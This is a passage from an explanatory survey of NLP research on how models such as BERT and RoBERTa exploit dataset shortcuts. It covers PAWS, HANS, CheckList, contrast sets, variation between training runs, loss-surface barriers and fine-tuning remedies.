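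Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a set in which shared words don't give away the answer. A program swapped words or names of the same type within a sentence and kept the result if a language model rated it about as likely as the original. People then corrected or rejected the new sentences, and five others judged whether each pair meant the same. The researchers kept only the pairs on which at least four of the five agreed. For instance, the program turned *Can a bad person become good?* into *Can a good person become bad?*

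For the Wikipedia part of PAWS, the team also translated sentences into German and back. This usually preserves the meaning, while swapping words usually changes it, so using both gave a more even mix of sentence pairs with the same meaning and pairs with different meanings.

BERT, fine-tuned on QQP, scored 90.5% on QQP's test data and 33.5% on the part of PAWS made from Quora questions. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "paraphrase" would have done almost as well. A simpler model, based only on single words and pairs of adjacent words, scored 83.2% on QQP and 29.0% on PAWS. A model can evidently do well on QQP with very little information about word order.

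PAWS doesn't test for the opposite mistake of rejecting a paraphrase because it uses different words. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) tests for it with paraphrases that share as few words as possible.

### BERT and the argument task

BERT's results on a test of argument show how a cue can produce a nearly human score. The test presents a claim, a reason for it and two possible *warrants*, which are assumptions, usually unstated, that connect a reason to a claim. "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" depends on the assumption that getting wet is bad. If getting wet were good, the rain would be a reason to leave the umbrella at home. The model has to choose the warrant that supports the claim.

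*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced a test that seems to require a good deal of knowledge about the world, and concluded that looking at which words occur was not enough to solve it. In a competition on the task, all but one system scored 60% or less, where guessing gives 50%.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were surprised when the larger version of BERT reached 77% accuracy, close to the 79.8% average of people without training on the task. The 77% came from the best of 20 training runs. The median was 71.2%, which was still high for a model with only 1,210 training examples.

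In the examples BERT found easy, they noticed that it was using particular words in the warrants, especially *not*. In 64% of all the examples, *not* appears in only one of the two warrants, and that warrant is the right one 61% of the time. In the test data, choosing the warrant with *not* is right only 52% of the time, so the word can't explain BERT's score by itself. Other words such as *is*, *do* and *are* were also clues, as were combinations such as *will not*.

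Niven and Kao then gave BERT only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason. This is the same idea as the hypothesis-only test for NLI. BERT's best run still scored 71%.

That left six points to explain. The best run was four points higher when BERT also received the reason, and two points higher when it received the claim instead. The paper adds these gains and concludes that cues account for all of the 77%. This sum is not very convincing because it uses the best runs from different experiments, and the median fell from 67.5% to 57.4% with the reason and to 50.3% with the claim.

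Their next experiment is much more persuasive. They made a copy of each test example with the opposite claim, which makes the other warrant the right one. Here is one example, slightly reworded:

| | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google's monopoly does no harm | Google's monopoly does harm |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Right warrant | Rival search engines do not send their users to Google | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google |
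| Wrong warrant | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google | Rival search engines do not send their users to Google |

Every warrant is now right in one example and wrong in another, so any rule that considers only the warrants scores exactly 50%. For example, a model that always picks the warrant with *not* gets the original right and the copy wrong. On this balanced set, BERT averaged 50%, and its best run scored 53%.

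The paper concludes that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes what BERT learned from these 1,210 examples, since even a slight grasp of the arguments should have raised its average above 50%. But those examples rewarded the use of cues, so the result doesn't show what BERT could have learned from better ones.

### Testing one ability at a time with CheckList

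Each of these sets was built to test a suspicion about one task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed CheckList, a general method borrowed from software testing. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and then writes up to three types of test for each.

The examples in the table come from sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The last column gives the share of cases that Google's commercial service got wrong in late 2019.

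| Type of test | What the tester does | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple examples with known answers | *I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't* should not be negative | 90.4% |
| Invariance | Makes a change that should not affect the answer | Replace *Cuba* with *Canada* in a tweet to an airline | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should affect the answer only in a known direction | Add *You are lame*, which should not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

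Only the minimum functionality test needs examples labeled with the correct answers. The other two compare a model's answers before and after a change to the text, so they can use unlabeled text, such as the tweets to airlines that Ribeiro and colleagues used.

The simple tests revealed failures that did not show up in ordinary data. BERT, fine-tuned on film reviews, misclassified 8.5% of the real review sentences that contained a negation, but 84.8% of sentences like *I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't*. RoBERTa misclassified only 7.2% of sentences like the plane example, but 30.2% of sentences like *I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great*.

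CheckList can also expose shortcuts that have little to do with grammar. The researchers showed short texts such as *John is not a doctor, Mary is* to a version of BERT trained on SQuAD and asked it who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time when the doctor was a woman, but wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time when the doctor was a man. With *secretary* in place of *doctor*, it made most of its errors when the secretary was a man.

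The method depends on the tester thinking of the right abilities to test, and a list helps a lot. In one experiment, 18 people each had two hours to test a version of BERT trained on QQP. Those without help found an average of 2.2 serious faults, those with a list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had tools for writing templates found 6.2.

### Contrast sets and the consistency score

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts on a dataset, usually its creators, to make small edits to its test examples that would usually change the right answer. An example and its edited versions form a *contrast set*. The edits leave most of the wording unchanged, so a model that relies on some cue in that wording will tend to repeat its old answer, which is now wrong.

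One of their tasks is to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In *They demanded talks with local US commanders*, the last phrase describes the talks. The experts changed the sentence to *They demanded talks with great urgency*, where the phrase describes how they demanded them. A program that uses only the words *demanded talks with* will get one of the two sentences wrong.

To measure this, the researchers use a consistency score, which gives credit only if a model gets a whole set right, including the original:

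consistency = (number of sets with every answer right) / (number of sets)

Suppose a model answers four sets, each with one original and two edits:

| Set | Original | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Whole set right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | yes |
| B | right | right | wrong | no |
| C | right | wrong | right | no |
| D | right | wrong | wrong | no |

The model scores 100% on the originals and 4 out of 8, or 50%, on the edits. Its consistency is 1 out of 4, or 25%.

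Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading model on each. Four of the results were:

| Task | Originals | Edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does this passage support the answer yes or no? | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Is this sentence true of two photos? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Which word does this phrase belong to? | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

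The consistency scores for different tasks aren't directly comparable, because larger sets are harder to get entirely right. Someone guessing on yes-or-no questions has a one in four chance of getting every answer right in a set of two examples, and a one in eight chance in a set of three. The 17.3% is still very low. Those sets have only two examples each, and the phrase could usually belong to just two words, so the program was mostly repeating its answer after the edit.

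To check whether the edits had made the examples harder, the researchers answered at least 100 originals and their edited versions from each of four datasets, avoiding any they had edited themselves. Their scores were 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited versions, while the models' scores on the same datasets fell by 5 to 15 points. Greater difficulty may explain part of the models' drop on some datasets, but not most of it.

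### What each method finds and misses

The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) distinguishes tests of particular abilities from data meant to fool a particular model. In practice, the two overlap. Jia and Liang wrote their distracting sentences with a suspected shortcut in mind, and they also chose the sentences that hurt each model's performance the most.

Templates are best for testing a suspicion that someone already has, because a consistent failure is fairly easy to interpret. In the CheckList experiment, people with template tools wrote an average of 198 examples per test, compared with 7 for those without help. Some people without the tools thought of the right ability to test but missed the fault because their few examples were too similar. But templates can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of, and the failure rate is weak evidence of how often a model will fail on real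 text. BERT's results on negation differ so much because real reviews rarely have the negation in the same place as the templates.

Hand edits can catch a shortcut that nobody has named, as long as the cue survives the edit. However, a wrong answer doesn't identify the cue. Experts can record what kind of edit they made, which narrows the possibilities, but two edits of the same kind may still differ in other ways. Most examples took one to three minutes to edit, but those about phrases took 15 minutes, so that set has only 150 edits. With so few, a weakness that affects one rare construction could easily be missed.

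Adversarial additions show that irrelevant text can change a model's answer. The right answer stays the same, so a program can alter a whole dataset without new labels, as Naik and colleagues did with MNLI. But unlike PAWS and contrast sets, these tests can't detect a model that fails to change its answer when it should. A model can also pass them for the wrong reason. In their main experiments, Jia and Liang put the distracting sentence at the end of the paragraph, so a model that ignored every paragraph's last sentence would have been unaffected.

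## Why do models adopt shortcuts?

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its *loss*, which measures how far the model's answers are from the correct labels. If a shortcut fits the training data as well as the intended rule does, reducing the loss does not favor the intended rule. How strongly training on MNLI discourages the three HANS heuristics therefore depends partly on how many of the training pairs contradict them.

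### How many pairs contradict the heuristics

McCoy and colleagues counted the pairs in MNLI's training data to which each heuristic applies. A pair supports the heuristic if its label is entailment and contradicts it otherwise. The heuristics are nested, so each row of the table includes the pairs in the rows below it.

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share the heuristic gets right |
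|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Only 261 of the 392,702 pairs in the training data, or about one in 1,500, contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. A model could get all of them wrong and still label 99.9% of its training data correctly.

Of these 261 pairs, 133 are weak evidence against the heuristic because the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in *I don't care* and *I care*. A model can get such pairs right by answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise has a negation, and still use the lexical overlap heuristic for everything else. That leaves 128 pairs as stronger evidence, or about one in 3,100.

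We can estimate how little this matters to the loss. The usual loss for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct label. Suppose a model that follows the heuristic gives the correct label a probability of only 1% on each of the 261 pairs. Each pair then has a loss of 4.6, but averaged over the whole training set they add very little:

261 × 4.6 / 392,702 ≈ 0.003

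Raising the probability of the correct label from 90% to 90.3% on every pair would reduce the model's average loss by about the same amount.

The imbalance probably comes from the way people write hypotheses. A crowdworker who has to write something false or uncertain has little reason to use only the premise's words. Because MNLI covers many genres, McCoy and colleagues suspect that any NLI dataset made this way would favor the heuristics.

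### The data or the architecture?

A model's design could also lead it to adopt shortcuts. DA doesn't represent word order, and no training data could have made up for that. For the other models, McCoy and colleagues weigh two pieces of evidence.

SPINN, which receives a parse of each sentence, did better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent non-entailments, although all three learned from the same data. McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that SPINN's design helped it use this evidence. The reasoning is sound, but the effect is small, and SPINN did worse than the other two on the entailments in both categories. Much of its advantage could therefore come from answering "non-entailment" more often, regardless of the correct answer.

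BERT does well on agreement tests but fails when subjects and objects are swapped, which points more clearly to the training data as the cause. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that fine-tuning on MNLI erased what BERT had learned from a far larger body of text. In their view, BERT still had the information about subjects and objects, but MNLI didn't make clear how that information affects whether one sentence implies another.

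They also cite earlier work in which InferSent, a recurrent network trained on SNLI, showed little sign of combining word meanings according to sentence structure. Other recurrent networks clearly did so after training on tasks that required it. When the team added HANS-like examples to the training data, every model except DA did very well on HANS.

Most of these models, then, had architectures that allowed a better rule, but MNLI did little to require one. Which of the available rules a particular model learns also depends heavily on chance.

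### One hundred training runs

For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained parameters and went through the training data three times. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the output layer added for NLI.

The 100 models performed almost identically on MNLI's development data, with accuracy ranging from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, any two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all were wrong on 526. The lexical overlap heuristic seems to have caused some of these shared errors on ordinary data. In one premise, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis says that he borrowed Whitebelly, and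 no model labeled the pair a contradiction.

On HANS, the same models differed enormously. The table shows the lowest, highest and average accuracy for some of the non-entailment templates.

| Non-entailment example | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
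| Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 14% | 70% | 41% |
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The managers near the scientist shouted. → The scientist shouted. | 0% | 35% | 12% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. → The athletes saw the author. | 0% | 3% | 0% |

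Accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments, averaged over their five templates, ranged from 5% to 55% across runs. It varied much less on the subsequence non-entailments (1% to 14%) and the constituent ones (3% to 24%). Every run labeled at least 93% of the lexical overlap entailments correctly, so the better runs did not score higher just by answering "non-entailment" more often.

The BERT model in the original HANS paper scored 16% on the lexical overlap non-entailments, well below the average of 28% over these 100 runs. That single result made BERT look somewhat worse at using word order than it typically is. Even so, the best of the 100 runs scored only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

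As the last two rows of the table show, all 100 runs fail on passives and on sentences with *or*, so the cause must be something the runs share, such as MNLI, the pretrained parameters or the length of training. Results on swapped subjects and objects vary between runs because they also depend on the random details of each run.

McCoy and colleagues contrast this with the way people learn a language. Children arrive at similar grammars even though they hear quite different sentences, while these models learned different rules from identical examples. The researchers suspect that many different parameter settings do equally well on MNLI, and that small random differences determine which one a training run reaches. They expect the runs would vary even more if each one also repeated the pretraining.

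### Separate regions of the loss surface

This explanation is a claim about the *loss surface*. If a model's parameters are a position on a map, its loss is the height of the ground there, and training moves the model downhill. The real map has as many dimensions as the model has parameters, about 110 million for this version of BERT. Two runs may end in the same valley or in separate valleys with higher ground between them.

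Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for such valleys using the same 100 models. They took two models with parameters θ_A and θ_B and mixed them in different proportions:

θ(α) = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from model B to model A. The researchers measured its loss on 512 MNLI examples at every tenth of the way. The height of the barrier between the two models is the largest amount by which the mixture's loss L exceeds what one would expect from the two ends:

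barrier = max over α of [ L(θ(α)) − (α L(θ_A) + (1 − α) L(θ_B)) ]

Suppose two models each have a loss of 0.45, and the mixture halfway between them has a loss of 0.60. The barrier is then 0.15. Juneja and colleagues used a slightly stricter measure, the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between the models, which also detects a temporary rise in loss where the loss is otherwise falling.

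They began with the five best and five worst models on the lexical overlap non-entailments. Loss stayed low along the lines between models in the same group, but lines from one group to the other crossed a barrier of higher loss. They then had a program divide all 100 models into two groups using only the barriers between them.

| Group | Models | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on lexical overlap non-entailments |
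|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 88 | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| Smaller | 12 | 83.9% | 9.6% |

The program had no HANS scores, so the large difference in the last column is good evidence that the groups reflect different ways of solving the task. Models that do well on the *constituent* non-entailments tend to belong to the smaller group, so that group isn't simply worse at everything. Juneja and colleagues therefore think that the smaller group mostly ignores sentence structure, while the larger group uses structure but tends to assume that a premise implies its constituents. On this reading, the larger group has learned a narrower heuristic rather than the intended rule.

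Most of the variation between runs is among models in the same region, though. The two regions may account for the very low scores, but within the larger group, scores on the lexical overlap non-entailments still have a standard deviation of 11 points, almost as much as the 12 points for all 100 models. The regions are also separate only along straight lines, since the researchers found curved paths between the groups along which the MNLI loss stays nearly constant.

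The pattern may not extend far beyond this model and dataset. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI did better on HANS and formed no clear groups. Models fine-tuned on Quora question pairs did form two groups, but the groups' average scores on PAWS, the set of pairs with reordered words, differed by only about one point.

Longer training did not reliably move the Quora models out of the worse group. As training went on, some models near the boundary drifted toward the better group, while models well inside either group moved closer to its center. For the models well inside a group, early fine-tuning seems to have settled which group they would join.

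In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) investigated where in the network the difference lies. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 models on the same part of HANS and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Combining two models from the same group barely affected accuracy on MNLI. Combining models from different groups also did little harm until more than three quarters of the layers came from the model supplying the early layers, when accuracy dropped markedly. The models therefore seem to process sentences in much the same way until the last few layers.

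This fits the idea that BERT has useful information about sentence structure and that the fine-tuned models differ in how they use it. The evidence is limited, though, because all 100 models started with identical pretrained layers. If fine-tuning changes the early layers less than the later ones, the early layers would stay similar whatever rule each model learned.

### Pretraining and rare counterexamples

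BERT did somewhat better on HANS than models trained only on MNLI. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) argue that pretraining helps a model learn more from the few fine-tuning examples that contradict a shortcut. On this account, BERT need not have already learned the right rules from its pretraining text.

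They compared models of two sizes with different amounts of pretraining, including a BERT with random starting parameters and no pretraining. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained on about ten times as much text. The HANS scores in the table are averages over both labels, so a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%.

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
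| BERT, smaller, without pretraining | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT, smaller | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT, larger | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa, larger | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

To find out where the improvement came from, Tu and colleagues removed MNLI pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. They ranked all the non-entailment pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, deleted more and more from the top of the list, and trained the models on what remained. HANS scores fell steadily. When the deletions reached 6.4% of the data, most pretrained models, like the models without pretraining, did no better than guessing. Deleting the same number of random pairs had no such effect.

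This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning data matters, but it doesn't show that a few pairs were responsible. Tu and colleagues found 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI whose hypotheses use only words from the premise. The HANS paper counted 261, perhaps because the two teams processed the text differently. Deleting 6.4% of the training data removes about 25,000 pairs, so most of the deleted hypotheses must have contained at least one word that wasn't in the premise.

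A similar but more precise experiment used question pairs. When the researchers trained BERT on the Quora pairs together with several other datasets, its accuracy on PAWS rose from 36.1% to 45.9%. They then deleted 228 of the roughly 364,000 Quora pairs (less than 0.1%), all of them non-paraphrases whose two questions had complete word overlap. Accuracy fell to 38.2%, erasing most of the gain, compared with 44.3% after they deleted 228 random pairs.

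The counterexamples also take longer to learn than the rest. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, the usual length of fine-tuning, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on non-entailment pairs with at least 80% word overlap took more than 15 passes to get close to zero. This is expected from the earlier calculation, because rare pairs contribute almost nothing to the average loss at the start, and their share grows as the model learns everything else. Some of BERT's failure on HANS therefore comes from stopping training when the MNLI score levels off.

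More counterexamples of one kind don't necessarily help with another. About 85% of the 727 pairs belong to HANS's lexical overlap category, where the smaller BERT improved most. Averaged over both labels, it scored 75.8% on that category, 59.1% on the constituent category and 52.7% on the subsequence category.

Some rules also take more examples to learn. Models that Tu and colleagues fine-tuned on HANS quickly reached 100% accuracy, but models fine-tuned on 11,990 training pairs from PAWS did not easily reach 90%. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words to 9.2 for HANS, and PAWS pairs often depend on subtle differences in structure. This may be why the larger models in the table hardly improved on PAWS when the team fine-tuned them on Quora pairs alone.

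### Knowing a feature and preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of pretraining data in *Learning Which Features Matter*, whereas Tu and colleagues changed the fine-tuning data. They tested separately whether a model can recognize a grammatical feature and whether it tends to use it. They trained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion.

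Their test set, MSGS, pairs four grammatical features with five surface features, such as the length of a sentence or whether it contains *the*. This gives 20 tasks in which a model sorts sentences into two classes. In the training data, the grammatical feature and the surface feature always agree, so either one is enough to get every label right. In the test data they conflict, so the model's answers show which one it learned. Here is one of the tasks:

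| Use | Sentence | Main verb ends in *-ing*? | Contains *the*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes |

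The training and test sentences come from different templates, so a model can't succeed by memorizing a template. The score is a correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical feature. It is 1 if the model always follows the grammatical feature, −1 if it always follows the surface feature, and 0 if it favors neither.

Warstadt and colleagues first checked whether the models could learn each feature when it was the only one that predicted the label, since a model can hardly rely on a feature it can't detect. Nearly all could, although the models with fewer than 100 million words of pretraining did poorly on two of the four grammatical features.

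When both features fit the training data, the 12 smaller-scale models mostly relied on the surface feature. Only the published RoBERTa used the grammatical feature with any regularity, and it still relied on the surface feature much of the time. So the models learned to recognize grammatical features from fairly little text but needed far more before they tended to rely on them. BERT behaved similarly on HANS, where it apparently had information about subjects and objects but often didn't use it.

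The preference also depended on the shortcut. Most models ignored sentence length even though it predicted the labels perfectly, but they relied heavily on whether a sentence was in title case.

The team then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones in which the features conflict and the label follows the grammatical feature. Models with 1 billion words of pretraining began to favor the grammatical feature when this share was between 0.1% and 0.3%. Those with 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those with 1 million never fully switched to it. In one task, the published RoBERTa needed ten such sentences out of 10,000. This supports Tu and colleagues' view that pretraining helps models learn from rare counterexamples.

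MNLI seems to contain plenty of counterexamples by comparison, since 11% of the pairs to which the lexical overlap heuristic applies contradict it. Yet BERT mostly failed on HANS. A likely reason is that each MSGS task depends on a single feature, whereas deciding whether one sentence implies another requires several kinds of knowledge at once. Warstadt and colleagues make a similar point to explain why RoBERTa still has trouble with NLI.

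It is also hard to say how much pretraining a model needs to develop a preference for grammar. Only one model was pretrained on more than 1 billion words, and its data included news and web pages as well as the encyclopedia articles and books that the other 12 used. The jump between 1 billion and 30 billion words may partly reflect this difference in sources.

### Is every link between a word and a label an artifact?

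So far, "shortcut" has meant a rule that someone has good reason to think is wrong. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a much broader definition. In a task that requires understanding language, they argue, no single word should carry any information about the label. They call a task that meets this condition a *competency problem*. With two labels, the condition is:

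p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ

Here y is the label and xᵢ means the word is present. The paper's main example is *amazing* in film reviews. Most reviews with this word are positive, so a program that sorts reviews can use it to predict the label. But *amazing* can also appear in a negation or a sarcastic remark, and a competent reader would consider the whole sentence. According to Gardner and colleagues, the correlation reflects how people tend to write reviews and provides very little evidence about whether a machine understands them.

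They also explain why such correlations are almost inevitable in data that people create. Imagine a writer who starts from a perfectly balanced supply of sentences, in which half of those with *amazing* are positive. Whenever a negative sentence with *amazing* comes up, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws another. For every positive sentence with the word that survives, 1 − r negative ones do, so the share of positive sentences becomes:

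p(positive | *amazing*) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 0.5 when r = 0, as it should be, about 0.56 when r = 0.2, and about 0.67 when r = 0.5. The number of sentences doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more data from the same writers won't remove the bias. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the results look similar, not that people write this way.

A larger dataset does make a small bias easier to detect. To test for one, the researchers compare a word's observed share of a label, p̂, with the share p₀ expected without bias, taking into account the number of times n that the word occurs:

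z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀ (1 − p₀) / n )

SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. Suppose 36% of a word's occurrences are in neutral examples. If the word occurs 100 times, z is about 0.6, which could easily be chance. If it occurs 10,000 times, z is about 5.7, which passes even the strict threshold the team used because it was testing 28,000 words at once.

Many SNLI words passed, including very common ones. The words *for* and *to* lean toward neutral, and *there* and *near* lean toward entailment. Rankings by pointwise mutual information, like the one that identified *nobody* and *sleeping*, tend to miss these words because their bias is slight.

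To test whether models pick up these slight biases, Gardner and colleagues gave a model fine-tuned on SNLI a single word as the premise or hypothesis and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The model had clearly learned the associations, but single words are very strange input, and the researchers concede that the experiment may not reflect how much weight the model gives these words in a full sentence.

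A stronger objection to the definition is that a simple feature can predict the label because of how English works. The paper contains an example, from the task of deciding whether a prepositional phrase belongs to a verb or a noun. After *have*, a phrase with *of* almost always belongs to the noun, because *have of* is archaic or odd English. Gardner and colleagues accept that this correlation is not an artifact. It involves a pair of words instead of one, but it is still a simple feature.

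Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a correlation between a word and a label is different from the effect of changing the word on the label. He uses a toy grammar that generates labeled sentences to show that each can occur without the other.

Film reviews can illustrate both cases. If critics like most of a director's films, the director's name will correlate with positive reviews, yet replacing it with another name wouldn't make a review any less positive. A model that relies on the name has learned a shortcut. For the opposite case, suppose a dataset contains only these four reviews, in equal numbers:

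| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| good | positive |
| not good | negative |
| bad | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Half of the reviews with *not* are positive, so the word alone doesn't help predict the label. But adding or removing *not* always reverses the label, so a model that ignored the word would get half of the reviews wrong.

Eisenstein concludes that individual words will correlate with labels except in very rare circumstances, so someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations are likely to cause errors. This seems a better guide for choosing what to test than the broader definition, under which *to* and *nobody* are both artifacts in SNLI. A researcher can't tell from the statistics alone which of the thousands of correlations would make a model fail on other text.

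Gardner and colleagues' condition still usefully describes ideal test data for language understanding, but meeting it for single words would not be enough. The lexical overlap heuristic depends on how the words of two sentences match, whatever those words are. Even if no word in a dataset correlated with any label, a model could still score well by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. Dataset builders could treat word overlap as another simple feature and balance that too, but Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice of which features count as simple is somewhat arbitrary.

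## Does extra training remove the shortcuts?

MNLI contains few pairs that contradict the heuristics, so one remedy is to add more. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 examples from the same 30 templates as HANS, without repeating any example from HANS. They retrained their four models on MNLI plus these examples, which increased the training data by about 8%. The table shows accuracy on the HANS non-entailments and on MNLI, before and after the examples were added.

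| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1% → 26% | 2% → 74% | 3% → 100% | 72.4% → 66.0% |
| ESIM | 1% → 100% | 2% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 77.3% → 77.6% |
| SPINN | 2% → 90% | 6% → 100% | 11% → 100% | 67.0% → 63.9% |
| BERT | 16% → 100% | 4% → 100% | 16% → 100% | 84.1% → 84.4% |

Accuracy on the entailments stayed above 90% for every model, so the gains did not come from answering "non-entailment" every time.

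DA is the exception because it doesn't receive word order. It can still learn that *unless* or *or* signals non-entailment, which is enough for the constituent templates.

The other three models could have reached these scores by learning how sentence structure affects what a premise implies, or by memorizing which label goes with each of the 30 templates. The test examples come from those same templates, so it's impossible to tell from the scores which they did.

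### Leaving out some of the templates

To test whether the models had only memorized templates, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six of the 30 templates out of the added data and tested the models on those six.

The most informative cases are those where the researchers left out both an entailment template and its non-entailment counterpart. A model that has learned the rule should get both right, while one that has learned only a general suspicion of such sentences will reject both. These are BERT's scores after training on MNLI alone and after training with the added data:

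| Templates left out | Entailment | Non-entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs (*certainly* / *probably*) | 100% → 96% | 8% → 84% |
| Prepositional phrases, lexical overlap | 100% → 100% | 25% → 97% |
| Relative clauses, lexical overlap | 99% → 100% | 18% → 84% |
| Clauses joined by *and* / *or* | 100% → 100% | 1% → 44% |
| Main clause in a sentence with *although* / *unless* | 100% → 97% | 0% → 17% |
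| Clause after *remembered* / *said* | 99% → 43% | 22% → 98% |
| Clause after *because* / *unless* | 100% → 3% | 49% → 100% |

The first three rows are good evidence that BERT learned more than templates. None of its added examples contained *certainly* or *probably*, yet it mostly accepted the clause after *certainly* and rejected it after *probably*. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the other added examples taught BERT not to accept every constituent, and that it therefore relied on what it had already learned about particular adverbs.

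In the last row, BERT rejected nearly everything, so its 100% on the non-entailments isn't evidence of perfect transfer. It even stopped accepting *The banker ran* after *Because the banker ran*, a valid inference it had always accepted before.

The results were worst for passives. In one experiment, the only passives in the added data were non-entailed, and BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. It had apparently learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive. In another experiment, the only passives in the added data were entailed, and BERT scored 0% on the non-entailed ones. The other three models also scored 0% in both experiments.

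BERT didn't always copy the label this way. When the added data included non-entailed conjunctions but no entailed ones, BERT still got all the entailed ones right. When the data included only entailed conjunctions, it got just 8% of the non-entailed ones right.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on pairs of comparative sentences that Dasgupta and colleagues had written in 2018. One such pair consists of a statement that one animal is not nastier than another and the same statement with the animals swapped. HANS has no comparatives and uses different vocabulary. The added data raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on the short non-entailed pairs, but only from 26% to 33% on the long ones.

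The result for short pairs is hard to explain by memorized templates. But a rule about word order should work equally well in long sentences, so what BERT had learned still depended partly on surface features of the HANS examples. McCoy and colleagues also attribute the difference between short and long pairs to the fact that most HANS examples are short.

### Inoculation

Extra training can also help explain why a model failed in the first place. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed giving a model a small dose of a challenge set, much as a vaccine exposes a patient to a pathogen, and watching how it responds. The procedure is:

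1. Train a model on the original dataset, and measure its accuracy on the original test set and the challenge set.
2. Fine-tune it on a small number of challenge examples, and stop when its score on the original development data no longer improves.
3. Measure both accuracies again, using challenge examples that the model has not trained on.

Liu and colleagues tried this with five of the NLI sets by Naik and colleagues and with the SQuAD paragraphs to which Jia and Liang had added a distracting sentence. They distinguish three outcomes:

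| Challenge score | Original score | What it suggests | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises close to the original score | Holds | The original training data lacked such examples | Sets that add "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the hypothesis |
| Hardly changes | Holds | This kind of model has trouble with such examples | Spelling errors; very long premises |
| Usually rises | Falls | The two datasets conflict in some way | Reasoning with numbers; SQuAD with distracting sentences |

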